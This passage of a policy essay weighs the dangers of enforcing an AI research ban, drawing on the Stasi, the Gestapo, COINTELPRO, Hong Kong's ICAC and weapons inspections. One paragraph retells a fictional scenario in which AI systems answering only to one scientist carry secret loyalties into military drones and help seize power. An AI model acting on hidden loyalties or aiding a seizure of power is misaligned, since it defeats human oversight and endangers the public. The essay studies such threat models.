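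It might be safer to use AI to find violations and leave arrests and closures to people. A bribed inspector could not easily hide a suspicious record if the system had sent copies to several offices, and an officer could still refuse an unlawful order to raid a newspaper. But officers could also refuse to raid a prohibited AI project because they were corrupt or unconvinced. A government cannot take away their ability to refuse without also removing the protection against unlawful orders.

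### A government that exempts itself

A ban that applied only to private developers would give the government a monopoly. The more effectively it stopped everyone else, the more valuable its own project would become. With a register of chips and researchers, it would also know what to requisition and whom to hire. It could defend its exemption by claiming it needed advanced AI to catch others building it.

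Some proposals for stronger enforcement include exemptions for the enforcer. Bostrom suggests that a world body enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons might keep some itself, in case anyone broke the agreement. He also says his argument allows for a single superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else. For AI, that would mean trusting one government with technology that nobody else could have.

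The government might not control its own AI project. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the United States moves all frontier AI into a single programme in 2030 to protect national security. The scientist in charge gradually replaces the staff with AI systems that answer only to him, which build secret loyalties into the army's new drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the scientist sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The scenario is fictional, but Forethought notes that a US congressional commission has already called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project.

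A treaty can make it harder for a state to exempt itself from the rules by letting rivals inspect each other. The United States would have a strong reason to look for a secret Chinese project, and China for an American one. This does not guarantee success, as the Soviet germ programme showed, but at least the inspectors would not work for the violator.

Mutual inspection protects citizens much less than it protects governments. American inspectors would want to know whether China was training a forbidden model, but might not care whether it was reading its citizens' conversations. The two governments might even prefer a deal without privacy rules, because dropping them would give neither an advantage over the other. The inspections could then catch every covert AI project while both states became more oppressive.

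### How long a tyranny could last

*The totalitarian threat* (Bryan Caplan, 2008) argues against accepting a world government as the cure for global dangers. Caplan, an economist, summarised his reasoning in a post on Econlib (2005). The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler lost a war after 12 years in power, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

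His answer depends on succession and foreign rivals. A regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. Future leaders lose that belief when they see how much better life is elsewhere, but a regime that cuts them off from the outside world falls behind its rivals. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no rivals.

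Advanced AI might solve the succession problem by removing a dictator's need for a devoted heir or devoted soldiers. Forethought suggests that the leaders of a successful coup could instruct AI systems to pursue their goals indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a dictator with a loyal force of drones and robots could suppress any uprising.

A treaty among independent countries would keep the foreign rivals that Caplan thinks essential, unless it required every country to adopt the same surveillance. Bostrom's argument tends to support such a requirement. He says that if one person could release a plague that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens closely enough, even out of respect for their rights, would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. If every country adopted this surveillance, people could not escape it by moving abroad.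 Inspecting chips in large data centres would require far less uniformity among countries.

In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan quotes the chapter's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 percent a century. He admits that the number involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. He worries that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for world government, and concludes from history that inaction is underrated.

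That lesson applies only if the fears are overblown. In the same post, Caplan doubts that AI threatens his life more than air travel does. Somebody who thinks AI is much more dangerous could accept his whole account of totalitarianism and still want a ban. But he estimated the risk of totalitarianism long before the AI systems of the 2020s existed, and AI that could solve the succession problem would be a good reason to raise that estimate.

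Suppose a ban reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1 percent to 3 percent. The ban would be worthwhile unless the tyranny were more than two and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. Some critics think it could be, even if the catastrophe were human extinction, because a permanent tyranny could cause suffering without end. If a chip register alone achieved the same reduction and raised the chance of tyranny by only 0.2 percentage points, the tyranny would have to be 25 times as bad. Nobody knows the real numbers, but supporters of a research ban need to show that it prevents enough danger beyond what a register would to justify the extra surveillance.

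Waiting until the danger is obvious is also risky. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system takes years to build, and that starting a well-designed one in calm times might keep a government from rushing to build a worse one in a crisis. But later governments would inherit the system, and its safeguards would be of little use unless they could also restrain a frightened or ruthless successor.

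## Informer states, police abuse and checks on enforcers

East Germany had one of the densest known networks of informers. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and used some 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or one informer for every 87 of the country's 16.4 million people. At the same density, a state would have about 350 informers among 30,000 AI researchers.

Most of these collaborators were very different from whistleblowers. Stasi officers recruited them, sometimes by blackmail, met them regularly and told them whom to watch. They reported on jokes, love affairs and plans to leave the country. An engineer who reports a hidden data centre is disclosing a single violation and has not been assigned to spy on colleagues. But a ban on research could push a state towards the Stasi's method, since the surest way to learn what researchers say to each other is to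 have an informer among them.

### What the informers cost

Economists have tried to measure the lasting damage. Comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already poor or discontented. Each East German district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited more heavily than others. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar people and industries but different numbers of informers. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compare such counties and use a statistical technique called instrumental variables to isolate the differences in informer numbers that came from district policy rather than local conditions.

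After German reunification in 1990, people in counties with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They had lower incomes, higher unemployment and lower rates of self-employment. Lichter and colleagues' 2015 paper, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, also found fewer patents per head in these counties. Their 2016 version of the study found that more people moved away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

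Every county had informers, so the study compares more surveillance with less and cannot directly measure life without the Stasi. District governments might also have differed in other ways that affected the economy, although Lichter and colleagues tested alternative explanations and rejected them. Some of the lost trust may come from people reading their own Stasi files, which they have been able to do since 1992, and finding out that a friend or spouse had informed on them. This is hard to separate from the effect of living under surveillance.

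The loss of trust in institutions matters for premise 2, that somebody will inform. People who distrust the authorities are less likely to go to them, so a state that plants informers everywhere may end up with fewer volunteers.

### Grudges and the Gestapo

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had a much smaller staff. In the late 1930s it had fewer than 300 people in the Düsseldorf region, for about 4 million inhabitants. The historian Robert Gellately argues in *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990) that the Gestapo could work only because ordinary Germans volunteered information.

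The sociologist Reinhard Mann sampled 825 of the Düsseldorf files and found that 26 percent of the cases began with a report from the public. He traced 37 percent of those reports to private conflicts, such as quarrels between neighbours or spouses, and 24 percent to loyalty to the regime. He could not identify a motive for the rest. Gellately found that reports from the public started 57 percent of the Würzburg cases about friendships and sexual relationships between Jews and other Germans.

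Eric Johnson objects in *Nazi Terror* (1999) that this picture makes the Gestapo look too passive. Its officers hunted Communists and Jews on their own initiative, using paid informers and brutal interrogations, and often treated other Germans leniently. Both historians may be right, since the police could rely on neighbours to report petty offences and on their own spies to find the people they most wanted to destroy.

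Many denouncers truthfully reported things like a husband listening to the BBC or a neighbour telling a joke about Hitler. A penalty for false reports would not have helped these victims, because the law itself was unjust. A law against dangerous AI has a far better purpose, but if it were vaguely worded, people could still use it to denounce a colleague whose job they wanted. A scientist could truthfully report that a rival had talked about a cheaper training method over dinner, and investigators would then have to read the rival's notes.

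### From Communists to civil rights leaders

Democracies have also misused informers. In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups. Its first target was the American Communist Party, which had real links to the Soviet Union. By 1968 the bureau had added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the student left. Agents spread rumours, wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people sacked. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with a letter he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

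The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters had approved more than 2,000 of these actions. It also found that the bureau had investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for Communist connections for more than 25 years, although an early report had noted that it tended to avoid Communists. Presidents of both parties had asked the bureau for political favours. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked for checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

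The committee put much of the blame on vague standards. An investigation into "subversion" had no natural end, because no agent could prove that a group would never fall under Communist influence. The committee cited an estimate by government auditors that only 1.3 percent of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations in 1974, or about 230, led to a conviction.

None of this required bribery. The agents were mostly obeying orders, as a state wants enforcers to do when the orders are good. An AI enforcement agency could make the same mistake if its officers could open a file on anyone who "might contribute" to superintelligence. A rule about chips would be harder to apply so broadly, because an investigation would end once inspectors had counted the chips.

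No insider is known to have exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programme in the 15 years it ran. In March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed files from it to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, closed the programme the following month. If a state relied on insiders to expose covert AI projects, citizens would probably have to rely on insiders to expose abuses by the enforcers too, but FBI staff kept this secret well.

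### Hong Kong takes the job away from the police

Hong Kong's police once investigated their own corruption (Hui 2014). Mok finds in *Corruption and Reforms in Colonial Hong Kong* that bribery was widespread in several government departments by the 1960s. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent, fled the colony while the police anti-corruption office was investigating him.

A Commission of Inquiry then considered whether to separate that office from the police. In February 1974 the governor, Murray MacLehose, replaced it with the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), whose head answered directly to him. The ICAC had wide powers of investigation, arrest and seizure, and under a 1971 law officials who could not explain their wealth could be prosecuted. The ICAC could not try anyone itself, as a British minister reminded Parliament when an MP asked how many police officers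 it had tried (Hansard, 1977).

Nearly half of the investigations by Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) concerned the police, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Corruption in Hong Kong* (1978). The largest began at a fruit market in the Yau Ma Tei district. *The Axe Falls*, the ICAC's history of the case, lists 262 suspects, most of them police officers. The commission arrested 119 of the suspects. More than 11,000 of the force's 17,000 officers signed a petition against the ICAC. On 28 October 1977, over 2,000 of them marched to police headquarters, and about 40 attacked the commission's offices, where staff barricaded themselves in.

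By 5 November the head of the police was no longer sure of his officers' loyalty, according to a British government *Background Note*. A South China Morning Post history says MacLehose seriously considered using British troops. Instead he declared a partial amnesty that day. The ICAC would normally ignore offences committed before 1 January 1977. The exceptions were cases where investigators had already confronted the suspect or obtained a warrant, where the suspect had left Hong Kong, or where the crime was especially "heinous".

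The ICAC dropped 83 investigations, and 55 of the 262 fruit market suspects went free. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *What can Hong Kong do to strengthen its anti-corruption agency*, calls the amnesty very unfair because guilty officers kept their money and honest investigators became discouraged.

But the amnesty did end the revolt. It did not cover most of the leading militants, who already faced proceedings, but it removed the fears of colleagues who had taken bribes. Two days later, representatives of all ranks pledged their loyalty.

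The amnesty may also have made future bribes less attractive. The official in the earlier example has a job worth $2 million and a 10 percent chance of being caught, so any bribe above $222,000 is worth taking. If that official also has a 50 percent chance of losing the job over old offences, the job is worth only about $1 million and the minimum bribe falls to $111,000. Forgiving the old offences raises the minimum back to $222,000. This works only if officials don't expect another amnesty. MacLehose helped by choosing a cut-off date ten months in the past, so nobody had time to take a last round of bribes before it.

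Complaints to the ICAC about police corruption fell from 1,443 in 1974 to 446 in 2007. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since people may stop complaining because they have given up. But the organised syndicates, in which whole police stations shared out the takings, did not recover. Raids were one cause. According to a paper published by UNAFEI, a United Nations crime-prevention institute, part of the decline in complaints about the public sector was also due to committees that promoted integrity in departments such as police and customs, and helped staff who had got into debt.

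This is probably the best evidence that a state can make a corrupt enforcement service much more honest. That change required a separate agency with strong powers and a governor willing to back it against most of the police. The commission had much less protection against the governor himself, who ended 83 investigations in a day. According to the British government, the matter was too urgent for him to consult his Executive Council.

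An agency that fights bribery may not prevent political abuse either, since its officers can take part in such abuse without being corrupt. In 2021 Hong Kong made it a crime to encourage people to cast blank votes. That November its anti-corruption agency, the ICAC, which also enforces election law, arrested people on suspicion of reposting such an appeal online.

Even a reasonable safeguard against abuse can serve corrupt officials. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Disturbances by police in Hong Kong* (1977) records that, along with the amnesty, MacLehose created a committee to monitor the ICAC and hear complaints against it. Investigators with such wide powers should be monitored, but many of the policemen who had demanded limits on the ICAC feared that it would catch them. An AI inspectorate should expect its most determined critics to include both defenders of civil liberties and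 owners of hidden chips.

### Overseers who must keep secrets

The United States chose a different kind of check after the Church Committee. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress created a secret court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the country. These bodies exist mainly to prevent abuse and do little about bribery.

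The congressional intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court depend on the government to tell them the truth. In the mid-1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua without informing the committees. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in November 1986. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency monitor some communications without going to the court, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* four years later.

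A few members of Congress knew about the NSA programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, told the vice president in a handwritten letter in July 2003 that he could not evaluate it because secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or outside experts. He kept a copy in a safe. An overseer in that position can later prove that he had doubts, but he has little power to stop the programme.

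Telling overseers what an agency is doing is not always enough to prevent abuse either. A secret US court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, publicly told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators knew this was untrue but could not say so. Edward Snowden's documents revealed the collection three months later. In 2015 an appeals court, hearing arguments from both sides, ruled that the law had never authorised it.

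The US government's own reviewers have uncovered smaller abuses. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database, including searches for protesters and for donors to a congressional campaign. Government reviewers had found these searches, and the FBI tightened its rules. Its searches for information about Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to under 60,000 in 2023, though the counting method changed, so the comparison is rough.

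On this record, oversight works fairly well against officials who break rules that their superiors want them to keep, but it has worked badly when a president wanted the rule broken. No programme of political sabotage as broad as COINTELPRO is known to have followed the reforms. That is some evidence that the reforms helped, but it is limited because COINTELPRO stayed hidden for 15 years.

### Inspectors on site

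An inspector who works at a site every day sees more than one who visits twice a year. Scher compares the auditors he proposes for AI companies to the full-time inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The government employs these inspectors, which avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, and moves them to another plant after at most seven years so they do not grow too close to the staff.

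Nuclear inspectors can still miss things. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. An NRC inspector had seen a photograph of rusty deposits on the lid two years earlier but had not recognised the danger. The agency had also let the plant run for several weeks beyond the date by which its staff first wanted an inspection. Nobody had to bribe the agency to get this delay, which its inspector general later concluded was driven largely by a wish to spare the owner expense.

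Rotation also has a drawback. Inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, may also serve for only seven years. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), its director-general complains that the limit makes it hard to keep specialised skills. In November 2024 the member states allowed him to rehire former inspectors, which he says has noticeably helped. An AI inspectorate would find it even harder to keep skilled staff, since it would be competing with technology companies that pay them extremely well.

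Resident inspectors make it harder for a company to hide what it is doing, but they offer little protection against their own government, which pays them and decides where they may go. Protection against the government requires outside inspectors.

### An inspection right that nobody uses

According to the OPCW, as of July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. No state appears to have done so by late November 2026 either, although the war in Sudan was an obvious reason to request one.

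The United States accuses Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that American diplomats demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors in July 2026. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection itself. By September several countries had taken the milder step of formally asking Sudan for clarification, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026).

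On 24 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed that her staff still had too little detailed information, and asked states with evidence to submit it, in confidence if necessary (The Leader, *No Seat in The Hague*, 2026). The Sudanese state news agency presented the same speech as a sign that the accusations were baseless (SUNA, *Soudan*, 2026).

Governments hold back from requesting an inspection, perhaps because inspectors would have to enter a war zone and an accuser might have to reveal its sources. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim that they had cleared it. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, already described such a request as "uncharted territory", and each year without one probably makes the first more of a political event.

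Many states have also done little to prepare. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that Dallafior warned in October 2026 that the organisation was running out of money because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time.

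The OPCW has found other ways to investigate, sending special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. These missions work best when the host wants an answer, as Britain did after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reports that Russia invited inspectors to look into the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but set such strict conditions that the visit had not taken place by late 2021.

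Syria shows how much a hostile government can hide even while inspectors are in the country. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites, and the OPCW verified that the declared weapons were destroyed. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed that dozens of munitions hidden by Assad had been found. The discovery had required a change of government, and the new government also handed over more than 100,000 documents.

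The AI treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection but makes it easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused country needs 31 votes. *Article X* of the AI text requires a majority of the council to vote in favour, so on a 15-member council, eight members could block an inspection by voting no or abstaining. The accused country would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved people ready, but a government could delay by objecting to most of the names.

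The AI text is stricter in one respect, which is how soon a host must admit inspectors. The chemical convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before the host must let them into the site. The AI text allows 24 hours from the agency's demand, and lets officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Emptying a large data centre in a day under those conditions would be very hard, but deleting the records of a forbidden training run might take only minutes.

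Scher suggests international search warrants, partly because national police may go easy on their own side and foreign police may overreach. An international judge, whom the host country had agreed to appoint, could approve each search. This is one of the few proposals that address both corruption and abuse, since a local official could not sell protection from the warrant and an inspector could not search a laboratory without the judge's approval. A government running its own covert project could still refuse to agree on a judge.

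### When secrecy protects the wrong people

Informers need secrecy to stay safe, but the officials who keep their secrets can abuse it. From the 1970s the FBI in Boston protected James "Whitey" Bulger, a gangster who was supposed to be informing on the Mafia. Bulger's handler, John Connolly, warned him about other people who were talking to the bureau. When Brian Halloran offered the FBI evidence against Bulger in 1982, Connolly told Bulger, who shot dead Halloran and a friend who was driving him home. Connolly's supervisor later admitted taking $7,000 from Bulger. Few people were allowed to know about the arrangement, and that secrecy protected Bulger and the agents he had corrupted.

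An office independent of the one that runs the informers could check the informer files. This would make it harder for a handler to sell a name or invent a source, but it would also give more people the chance to betray an informer. Only a few overseers should therefore see names, and they need the right to act on what they find, which Senator Rockefeller did not have.

Another possibility is to open the files later, as Germany did with the Stasi's records. Victims learned who had spied on them, and some officials lost their jobs. It also meant that the Stasi's promise of secrecy to its informers had lasted only as long as East Germany did. People who had betrayed their friends perhaps deserved to be exposed, but an engineer thinking of reporting a government's covert AI project might fear the same exposure, since the next government could be friendlier to the people in the report.

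The conflict is milder when an informer's report leads to physical evidence. If someone reports an undeclared hall of chips, inspectors can find it and prosecutors can rely on what the inspectors found, without naming the informer in court. But in a case about forbidden research, the accusation may be the main evidence, and the accused can hardly answer it without knowing who made it.
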